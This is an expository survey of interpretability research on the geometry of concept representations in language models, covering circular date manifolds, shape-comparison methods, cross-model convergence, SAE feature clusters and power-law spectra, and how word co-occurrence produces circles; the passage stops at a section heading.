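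The circles may not be completely flat. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) scaled Mistral's representations of days and months to length 1 and plotted them in three dimensions. The points form a ring when seen from above, but from the side the ring bends up and down. GPT-2's representations of years also form a bent curve.

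Modell and colleagues suggest that when a representation curves through more dimensions, later layers can compute more from it in one step by taking weighted sums of its coordinates. If years lay on a straight line, any weighted sum of their coordinates would rise or fall steadily with the year, so it could not be high for 1914 to 1918 and low before and after. If years lie on a curve that bends through more dimensions, a weighted sum can pick out such a period.

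### Distance along a curve

If representations lie along a curve, the straight-line distance between two of them can be a poor measure of how different the concepts are. Modell and colleagues give conditions under which distance along the curve is a good measure.

They treat a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. For years, the distance might be the number of years between them. For dates, it might be the number of days going the shorter way round the calendar. Their first hypothesis is that values and representations correspond one to one and continuously, so that a timeline becomes an unbroken curve and a yearly cycle becomes a closed loop. (For weekdays, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the representations behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.)

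Their second hypothesis is that for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on distance and falls as distance grows:

cosine(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

Here φ(z) is the representation of the value z, scaled to length 1, d is the distance between values, and g is some function that decreases at zero. From these two hypotheses they prove that

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

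where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. The reasoning is short. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. For very close values, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the squared distance is about −2g′(0)d². Every small step in the concept is therefore stretched by the same factor, √(−2g′(0)). Since a long path is made of small steps, the whole path is stretched by that factor too.

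If the factor were 0.2 per year, for example, 30 years would cover a length of 6 along the curve, but the straight-line distance between the two ends could not exceed 2 because both vectors have length 1. The length of the shortest path along the manifold is proportional to distance in the concept, even where the straight-line distance is not.

Modell and colleagues tested this on years in GPT-2 and on colours and dates in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors. To estimate distance along the manifold, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points through these links. For dates, these distances correlated at 0.97 with distance round the calendar. Colours appeared in the order of the colour wheel, but the distances between them only weakly matched distances round the wheel.

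The years were in almost perfect order along their curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation between the two sets of distances rose to 0.99. On that scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is more than four times as wide as the gap between 1900 and 1910.

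The good fit for years is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the logarithmic scale was chosen after the plain one had failed. Defining the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them would always make the theory fit, so it can be tested only if researchers fix the concept's distances in advance. Estimates of distance along a curve are also fragile, because a single link between two distant parts of the curve creates a false shortcut. Modell and colleagues say that such links often have to be removed by hand.

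### Comparing rival shapes

A plot that looks like a circle doesn't show that a circle fits better than a line or a set of clusters. To compare them, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from the shapes themselves. Each shape implies a distance between every pair of labels. For dates, let y run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and let δ be the difference between two dates. Four of the shapes then give these distances:

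| Shape | Distance | 1 January to 2 July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ) | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters, one per season | 0 in the same season, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 |

For each shape, the method looks for a linear projection W of the activations that reproduces these distances as closely as possible, by minimising

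loss = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of activations xᵢ and xⱼ. Tiblias and colleagues projected into three dimensions and scored each shape on activations that they had not used in fitting:

stress = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance the shape implies for the pair. Stress is zero if the projected distances match dᵢⱼ exactly, and the shape with the lowest stress is the best fit.

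The experiments used short prompts about three people. A typical prompt gave the date each person took a bus and ended with "The first person that took a bus was". At the last token, a circle best fitted the representations of dates. For durations, from one day to four years, the best fit was a line with logarithmic spacing, on which a step from days to weeks is about as long as one from months to years. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map or a cylinder in all three models tested.

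The result for cities complicates the example of latitude and longitude, which would be separable if a model stored them as independent coordinates on a flat map. On a sphere, each place has three coordinates whose squares add up to a constant. These coordinates can't be independent, so location would count as one irreducible feature.

The best-fitting shape also depended on the question. When the question was who was born in spring rather than who was oldest, the same dates formed clusters instead of a circle. At the end of a prompt, the shape reflects what the model has to answer, so a circle is not the only way these models represent dates.

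Tiblias and colleagues checked that the method doesn't find shapes in just any data by shuffling the labels, which made the fit far worse. But the stress scores of different shapes were often so close that the researchers had to resample the data 500 times to tell the best-fitting shape from the second best. They also warn that the labels for durations were logarithmically spaced, which could have produced the logarithmic line. The method can only be used to compare shapes that researchers specify in advance.

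### Whether different models share a geometry

For most tasks, the same shape fit best in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Tiblias and colleagues take this as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a common representation. In 2026, several groups tested that claim on much larger sets of words.

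Researchers compare two models by the relations between words rather than by their coordinates, because the spaces may differ in dimension and rotation. The most common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, researchers subtract the average word vector from each word's vector, then make a table for each model of the dot products between every pair of words. CKA is essentially the cosine between the two tables. It equals 1 if one model's points are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's, and is near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

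In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models from six families. At matching depths, CKA was above 0.7 for most of the pairs they show. It was much lower when they shuffled words among the prompts, and it was also lower when they compared a language model with static word embeddings. They conclude that the models share more than co-occurrence statistics. The comparison shows that the models share more than static embeddings capture, but they could have learned this shared structure from richer patterns in similar text. Some of the models are also related, since three are compressed versions of a fourth.

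The agreement between models extended to how context changes a word's activation. Hu and colleagues measured how each word's activation shifted when a neutral prompt was replaced with one about, for example, a typical situation involving that word. The direction of the shift differed between words, but the pattern of shifts in Qwen2.5-7B helped predict the shifts of unseen words in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models, while a shuffled version of the pattern did not.

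*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found a similar result for the steps between concepts, like the step from "man" to "woman". After one language model's space was rotated onto another's, matching steps had an average similarity of 0.91, compared with almost zero for untrained networks.

Part of this agreement may come from the vectors models use to score the next token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions in which a change to the activation would most affect each word's score. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, similarity measured by CKA rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. But when the researchers reset the layers of ten models to random values and kept only the trained output vectors, a version of the measure was still 0.57.

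Shared training text is another possible cause. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) removes much of it by using models trained separately, each on a different body of text in a single language. A rotation could still align their representations of translated sentences, and the match improved with more data, larger models and more closely related languages. The rotation is needed because two models' representations can have the same shape but lie along different directions. A probe fitted in one space works in another without refitting only if both store the information along the same directions, as *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) points out.

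Researchers also disagree about whether the whole arrangement converges or only its neighbourhoods. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a model's width and depth can inflate similarity scores. After correcting for this, it found little evidence that the overall geometry converges, though models still agreed on which items are close neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself can remove the global trend when applied to the best score over many layers, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that, in vision and language models, relations between items converged both locally and globally, but exact distances agreed much less.

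Agreement also weakens when researchers look at finer groupings. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) sorted token activations into curved clusters and tested whether two models grouped the same tokens together. Qwen3 models of different sizes agreed strongly, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B agreed only weakly. Linear CKA between the layers of a single model was nearly at its maximum for many layers and missed differences that showed up in the clusters. The clustering result is limited because fewer than half of the tokens typically fell into any cluster, and because Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, which the comparison had to average over.

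*Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that transformers, other kinds of language model and older static word embeddings all represent numbers with components that repeat at regular intervals. Only some of them have these components arranged so that a probe can read off a number's remainder after division.

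## Crystals, lobes and the overall shape of the feature cloud

The circles and curves described so far each belong to a single concept. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues studied how thousands of concepts lie relative to one another. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma-2-2b from the public Gemma Scope collection, each with about 16,000 dictionary vectors. They scaled each vector to length 1 and treated the results as a cloud of points. They looked for small patterns of four points, large regions with a common subject, and an overall shape.

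### Parallelograms and trapezoids

Four concepts a, b, c and d form a parallelogram if the step from a to b matches the step from c to d in both direction and length:

b − a ≈ d − c

They form a trapezoid if the two steps point the same way but may differ in length:

b − a ≈ k(d − c), with k > 0

Li and colleagues use the term "crystals" for two arrangements of four concepts, parallelograms and trapezoids. A perfect parallelogram of man, woman, king and queen would contain two meaningful steps, one for gender and one for royalty. A trapezoid needs only one meaningful step, such as the step from a country to its capital in their main example of Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern.

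To find crystals, they subtracted the vectors from one another in pairs and clustered the differences. If the model has a direction for "capital of", the differences between many countries and their capitals should fall into one cluster. Clustering the unscaled differences finds parallelograms, and scaling them to length 1 first finds trapezoids.

The search among SAE features found mostly noise, perhaps unsurprisingly, since 16,000 vectors make more than 100 million pairs and most pairs have no meaningful relation. To find out why, the researchers turned to the activations in Gemma-2-2b's early layers, where many SAE features correspond to a single token. They used lists of word pairs with known relations, so they didn't have to discover the relations themselves. Even so, most candidate quadruplets were far from parallelograms or trapezoids.

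### Removing distractor directions

One cause was word length, which the first principal component mainly tracks in the earliest layer. In an invented example with two coordinates, the first is the number of letters and the second is 0 for a country and 3 for a capital. Austria is then (7, 0), Vienna (6, 3), Switzerland (11, 0) and Bern (4, 3). The step from Austria to Vienna is (−1, 3) and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (−7, 3). These are 48 degrees apart, but they become identical when the first coordinate is removed.

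Li and colleagues call properties like word length, which have nothing to do with meaning, distractor features. Li and colleagues could not interpret all of the distractors they found. To remove them, they used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions w that make this ratio as large as possible:

(wᵀBw) / (wᵀSw)

B describes how the average step varies between relations, such as "capital of" and "past tense of", and S describes how steps vary within a relation. In the example, the two country-to-capital steps differ greatly in length, so the direction for length has a large denominator and the method discards it. Projecting the real activations onto the best directions made the clusters much tighter and brought the four points for Austria and Switzerland much closer to a trapezoid.

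The method requires each word pair to be labeled with its relation in advance, so the improvement could come from overfitting. With only a few hundred word pairs, the method could produce tight clusters even if the labels were random, as a probe with thousands of weights could. A convincing test would fit the directions on some countries and check whether they also straighten the steps for others, but Li and colleagues report no such test. They did find that the relations were easier to separate in layer 12 than in early layers, which is some evidence against pure overfitting because random labels should be about equally easy to separate in every layer.

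The improved trapezoids are also made of activations, not SAE features, so they don't show that the dictionary contains crystals. The paper's preprint concludes that removing distractors reveals crystals, but the later version in the journal *Entropy* states only that it may reveal them.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested a similar idea on Llama-2-7B without fitting anything to the word pairs. They used the model's attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer that copy information between tokens. Multiplying an activation by a head's weights extracts the information that head would copy. Earlier work had identified heads that copy a word's meaning rather than its spelling, and Feucht and colleagues added up the weights of the top 80 to make a single transformation.

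They then checked whether Athens − Greece + China landed nearest to Beijing. They report 80% accuracy with the transformation and 47% with the unchanged activations. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as prompting Llama-2-7B with five examples. A transformation made from all the attention heads did worse on most relations, so using trained weights doesn't by itself explain the gain. Heads that copy exact tokens worked best for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

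These results are stronger evidence than the discriminant analysis that unrelated information hides parallelograms, because no one used the country-capital pairs to choose the weights. The test was easier than a search of the whole vocabulary, since the candidate answers came only from the word list for each relation. Some relations can't form parallelograms at all. If v is the step from "possible" to "impossible", the step back is −v. Both steps lead to an opposite, so a single direction for "opposite" would require v = −v, which is true only if v is zero.

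### Lobes of features that fire together

To look for larger structure, Li and colleagues grouped features by when they are active and then checked whether the groups were also close together in space. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through Gemma-2-2b and used an SAE to break the layer 12 activations into features, about 41 of which were active on a typical token. They counted a feature as firing if its coefficient was above 1, and two features as firing together if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens. This window is wide enough to pick up features that share a subject even if they never respond to the same word.

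They measured how strongly two features go together with the phi coefficient:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁• m₀• m•₁ m•₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one does. The terms under the root are the total numbers of blocks in which each feature fires or doesn't fire. Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they fire together in 10 blocks, the number expected by chance, φ is 0. If they fire together in 50, φ is 0.44.

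Li and colleagues then grouped the features by spectral clustering. This method treats the features as a network, with phi as the strength of each link, and divides it into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. It did not use the positions of the vectors. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group mainly split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. In a two-dimensional plot of the dictionary vectors, the groups occupied visibly different regions, which the researchers call lobes by analogy with the brain. They repeated the analysis with four other measures of how features fire together and found the code and mathematics lobe each time, though phi gave the closest match to the geometry.

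Because two-dimensional plots can distort distances, they ran two tests on the original vectors. First, they grouped the vectors by cosine similarity and measured the groups' agreement with the lobes using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled group labels. Second, they trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its vector and tested it on a held-out 20% of the features. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for classifiers trained on random directions.

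### What the significance tests leave open

Those figures measure how confidently one can reject chance, and they would be large even for a weak pattern. Suppose 16,000 features are split equally between two lobes, and someone guesses each feature's lobe at random. On average, 50% of the guesses will be right, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. An accuracy of only 55% would therefore be more than 12 standard deviations above chance.

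The tests rule out Li and colleagues' null hypothesis that features that fire together are scattered evenly through the space, but they don't show that the lobes are separate. Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the data has no gaps. A cloud that shaded gradually from code at one end to conversation at the other would pass both tests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also grouped SAE features that fire together, but it used a different clustering method and kept 814 clusters, so the number of groups depends heavily on the method.

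Shuffled labels and random directions also remove any link between position and firing that the SAE itself creates. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that features less than 90 degrees apart must mathematically occur together, because an activation that extends along one direction also extends along the other. They don't always, since an SAE can ignore weak responses. An SAE detects a feature with one vector and reconstructs it with another, and Li and colleagues used only the reconstruction vectors for their geometry. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found a median angle of 24 to 50 degrees between the two vectors, depending on the SAE. Unrelated directions would be much farther apart, so some of the link between firing and position probably exists in any SAE.

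This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also compared each feature with its nearest neighbours and found that closer features fired together more often, but this link was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. If it came only from the way an SAE works, it should be similar in both layers. A better comparison would use an SAE trained on artificial activations that have no separate subjects. If that SAE's features formed equally strong lobes, the lobes in Gemma-2-2b would be weak evidence about the model.

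SAE training can also move dictionary vectors closer together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that an SAE mixes parts of correlated features when it has fewer dictionary vectors than the model has features. They think both conditions, correlated features and too few vectors, almost certainly hold for language models, and the problem is worse for smaller dictionaries. The dictionary that Li and colleagues studied is small, with 16,000 vectors, whereas *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) describes dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million vectors for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

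Larger dictionaries also create close neighbours by splitting features. The smallest Claude dictionary had one "San Francisco" feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The new features were close together and more specific. A tight group of vectors may therefore reflect how finely the SAE has divided one concept. The vectors may also each capture part of one curved manifold, a possibility that Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* explores with synthetic data.

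### Lobes in other models

No one appears to have repeated the lobe tests on a second language model, but several studies have found related patterns. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the distance between dictionary vectors roughly matched how closely related the concepts were. The nearest neighbours of the features examined, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, had related meanings. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) selected features that respond to informal language in several languages and found that their dictionary vectors were more alike than those of random features. Like the lobes, these features were grouped by what they respond to, but they are only one small set, so the result doesn't show that the whole dictionary divides into regions.

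By contrast, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) analysed a dictionary of 32,000 vectors for DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels, and found no clear division into groups based on which vectors fired together. The vectors were still spread unevenly through the space. Most pairs were only weakly aligned, but some vectors formed tight clusters, and the 100 vectors most useful for a given task, such as estimating depth, were more alike than 100 random ones.

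The two results may be compatible. Li and colleagues claim only that features cluster at a coarse enough scale, and their tests don't require clear divisions between the groups. With thousands of features, shuffling the labels would very rarely produce even a weak link between closeness and joint firing, so a dictionary without clear groups could still pass their tests. The image model might also organize its features differently from a language model. Applying the same measures to both kinds of model would help separate these explanations.

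### The shape of the whole cloud

If the dictionary vectors pointed in all directions equally, the cloud would be round. To measure its shape, Li and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along one principal component, so a round cloud's eigenvalues would be equal apart from sampling variation. For 16,384 random points in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b's activations, they would range from about 0.4 to 1.9 times the average.

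The eigenvalues of the real cloud fell much faster and roughly followed a power law:

λₖ ≈ λ₁k^(−α)

Here λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue. On a log-log plot, a power law is a straight line with slope −α. Li and colleagues fitted such a line to the 100 largest eigenvalues in each layer. The table gives three of the slopes and what each implies about the cloud.

| Layer | Slope | Variance along 1st component ÷ variance along 100th | Width along 1st component ÷ width along 100th |
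|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Li and colleagues compare the shape to a "fractal cucumber", because its width keeps shrinking by the same rule from one dimension to the next. The narrowing is gradual. Even in layer 12, the cloud is only about three times as wide along its first component as along its hundredth, and the top ten components hold about a quarter of the variance in the top hundred. The researchers suggest that the steeper slope in the middle layers may come from a bottleneck, in which the model compresses information into fewer dimensions to represent abstract concepts efficiently, but the slopes alone aren't enough to test this.

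Other dictionaries also have uneven shapes. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found this in SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* found it in DINOv2. Peter and Søgaard (2025) replicated the power law itself in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of three sizes, from about 16,000 to 65,000 vectors, on activations from the second layer of Gemma-2-2b. Straight lines fitted the eigenvalues with R² between 0.916 and 0.922.

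The slopes in the replication ranged from −0.54 to −0.72. All of them are steeper than any slope Li and colleagues quoted, even though they come from an early layer, where Li and colleagues found shallow slopes. Some of the gap may come from the range of eigenvalues used to fit the line, since the smallest ones drop off abruptly and would steepen any line that included them. The two groups also used different kinds of SAE. The one Li and colleagues used ignores coefficients below a learned threshold, while Peter and Søgaard's keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues showed with synthetic data that each kind of SAE has built-in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these affect which concepts it can find. The replication therefore supports the finding that the cloud is uneven, but not any particular slope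 for a layer.

A good straight-line fit is also weak evidence for an exact power law, because the eigenvalues in the table fall by less than a factor of ten and many kinds of curve look nearly straight over such a short range. A power law would not be special to concepts either. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) notes that researchers have reported power laws in the mouse visual cortex, image models and language models, and that natural data often follow one before any network has processed them.

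Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the SAE features fell much faster than those of Gemma-2-2b's activations, and they leave the cause to future work. Even if the dictionary inherits its shape from the activations, that alone would not explain why it is more uneven than they are. *Into the Rabbit Hull* suggests how such inheritance may happen. An SAE that minimises squared error gains most by accurately reconstructing the directions in which activations vary most, so it may place more of its vectors there.

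### Clustering entropy

Two clouds can have the same eigenvalues even if one is smooth and the other consists of tight clumps. To tell them apart, Li and colleagues used entropy, which is high when points are spread out and low when they are concentrated. They estimated it from the distance rᵢ between each point and one of its nearest neighbours:

H ≈ (d/n) Σ log rᵢ + constant

Here n is the number of points and d is the number of dimensions, which the researchers reduced to 100. Clumped points have close neighbours and therefore low entropy. For a given set of eigenvalues, the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution has the highest possible entropy, so the researchers defined

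clustering entropy = H_Gauss − H

A Gaussian cloud scores 0, and a clumpier one scores higher. Suppose, in one dimension, that half the points lie around −1 and half around 1, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single Gaussian with the same overall variance has an entropy of 1.42 and the two clumps have an entropy of −0.19, so the clustering entropy is the difference, about 1.6.

The layer-by-layer results are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues state that the cloud is strongly clustered, especially in the middle layers, and that clustering entropy is reduced there. But by their definition, stronger clustering should raise clustering entropy. They may have meant that the plain entropy H is lower.

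The published formula for H_Gauss also mistakenly adds the full sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues instead of half of it. If this is only a misprint, the results are unaffected. If the calculation used the same formula, the comparison between layers would mix clustering with the overall volume of the cloud, which also changes from layer to layer. Even with the correct formula, entropy is difficult to estimate from 16,000 points in 100 dimensions. Running the same estimator on random Gaussian points with the same eigenvalues would show how much of the result comes from the estimator.

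Any departure from a Gaussian shape, including a ring or a curve, raises the value, so even a correct value would not show what kind of structure is present. Li and colleagues say that the differences between layers might come from crystals, lobes or something else.

They also acknowledge that they describe the structure but don't explain why it forms. The theory of superposition requires only that most feature directions be nearly perpendicular, which doesn't explain why code features gather in one region. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, which the paper cites, had already argued that the positions of features hold important information that superposition can't account for, and that models very likely use this information in their computations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) instead propose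 extending the theory to include features that tend to occur together. A small network that they trained only to compress lists of words from Wikipedia formed clusters of related words.

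## How word statistics can produce the same shapes

Static word embeddings also place the months on a circle, and Karkada and colleagues argue that language models get many of their shapes from the same source, which is how often words occur together. They count how often pairs of words co-occur in Wikipedia, derive mathematically the shape that a given set of words should form, and compare it with word embeddings and with a language model's activations.

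### From co-occurrence to coordinates

The derivation starts from the table of co-occurrence scores. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j turn up near each other, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of the two words. The entry for the pair is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This score is 0 when the words co-occur as often as they would by chance, and always lies between −2 and 2. For moderate values, it is close to the logarithm of the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence. A pair that co-occurs 1.5 times as often as by chance has a score of 0.40 and a logarithm of 0.41. For a pair that co-occurs five times as often as by chance, the score is 1.33 and the logarithm is 1.61.

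The link from this table to the embeddings comes from earlier work. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied a simplified version of word2vec, the family of algorithms that includes skip-gram, and found that it behaves very much like the original. Training it amounts to choosing word vectors w that make this sum as small as possible:

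Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

The dot product of two word vectors therefore copies the score for that pair, as far as the number of dimensions allows.

The best copy uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table:

Mv = λv

The factor λ, called the eigenvalue, measures how strong that pattern is in the table. If each word vector has d coordinates, the best vectors use the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the coordinate of word i along eigenvector v is √λ × v(i).

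Karkada and colleagues then need one assumption to get a circle, which is that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In the part of the table that covers months, each row is then the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines.

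The proof takes one line. Number the months from 0 to 11, let C(m) be the score for months m apart, and try a cosine wave that completes k cycles a year. Multiplying it by row i of the table gives

Σ C(m) cos(2πk(i + m)/12) = cos(2πki/12) × Σ C(m) cos(2πkm/12)

where the sums run over all twelve values of m. The sine terms cancel because the score is the same for m months ahead as for m months behind. The result is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. A sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue. For k = 1, each month therefore has one coordinate that follows a cosine and one that follows a sine, with equal amplitudes, and those are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

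### Four seasons on a circle

The four seasons make an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) by the winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the summer row −0.8 and the autumn row 0. The pattern has come back multiplied by 0.8, so 0.8 is its eigenvalue. Scaling each of the four eigenvectors to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the seasons' coordinates:

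| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

All four seasons have the same value on the coordinate with the largest eigenvalue, so subtracting the average vector, as is standard before finding principal components, removes that coordinate. The two components with eigenvalue 0.8 then come first, and they place the seasons in order on a circle of radius 0.63. The last component raises winter and summer slightly and lowers spring and autumn, so the ring isn't flat. With twelve months, the wave that completes two cycles a year bends the ring in the same way. This explains the bent ring of months that Modell and colleagues plotted for Mistral, a saddle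 shape that some researchers call a "Pringle".

The circle dominates when co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance around the cycle, as it does for the months in Wikipedia. Symmetry alone is not enough. If opposite seasons scored 0.5 and neighbours 0.2, the table would still be circulant, but the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the circle only 0.5, so the leading component would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

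### Rippled timelines and linear probes

Years don't repeat, so their table has no wrap-around, and the circulant proof no longer applies. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for scores that decay exponentially with the gap between two years:

C(Δ) = e^(−Δ/σ)

They scale the sequence to run from −1 to 1, and σ sets how quickly the score falls. The eigenvectors are again sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. If σ is 1, for example, the slowest wave completes about two-thirds of a cycle between the first year and the last, so the curve stays open. A wave that turns through k radians per unit of length has the amplitude

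a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

Faster waves have smaller amplitudes, so a plot of the top two components shows a smooth open curve. The ripples that other researchers noticed appear only in plots with more components.

Real years don't always fit the symmetry assumption. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curves have kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years co-occur with others in unusual ways. The uneven spacing of years that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2 is a larger departure, because under exact symmetry the squared distance between two years is 2C(0) − 2C(Δ), which makes every one-year step the same length.

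The waves also explain why a linear probe can read off a date or a latitude, even though no single component contains it. A steadily rising quantity is a sum of sine waves:

x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

This holds for x between −1 and 1. A linear probe computes weighted sums, so it can add up the waves that the embeddings contain. With only the slowest wave, R² is 0.61, close to the limit of 0.66 for predicting a weekday's number from a perfect circle. With the five slowest waves, R² is 0.89.

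For concepts that wrap around, Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe using the top r components can achieve a squared error, as a share of the total variation, of at most

(6/π²) / ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

D is the number of dimensions of the concept, and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions (2 for a line and π for a plane). For large r, halving the error takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes can get the order right with a few components but need many more to get the coordinates right.

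The researchers tested the prediction on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 of them. The error on those 60 years fell at about the predicted rate. The theorem guarantees only that a good probe exists, and finding it from limited data is harder. Without ridge regression, the error on held-out years rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training years.

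### The match with embeddings and language models

To compare the predictions with real text, Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences among the 25,000 most common words in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They computed the embeddings directly from these counts instead of training them step by step. Much as predicted, the years formed a rippled curve, and the months formed a circle once the researchers calculated the components without "May". That word is also a common verb, which pulls it off the circle.

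*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* measures the match for months, using a smaller sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia. A table in which each score depended only on the gap between months accounted for 87% of the variation in the real scores. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months.

Karkada and colleagues then gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the activation at the last token. The months again formed a circle and the years a curve. But because Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had unusually similar activations, a similarity that word co-occurrence doesn't predict.

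For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between two states, and computed which patterns should be strongest. These varied slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other. Similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, in a Google model that turns whole texts into vectors, and in Gemma 2 2B. This evidence is less rigorous than the evidence for months. The researchers chose the rate of decay by eye, though they say the choice makes little difference, and judged the match by comparing maps. They also set aside Gemma's strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

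In its simplest form, the mathematics requires that no eigenvalue be negative, because √λ would then have no real value, but about half the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table are negative. When the algorithm learns separate vectors for words and for their contexts, the patterns with negative eigenvalues also enter the embeddings, with the minus signs dropped from those eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues show that the shapes still appear if the positive and negative parts of the table each have the symmetry. Their predictions are generally wrong about the overall size of the waves but roughly right about their frequencies and relative sizes.

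### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

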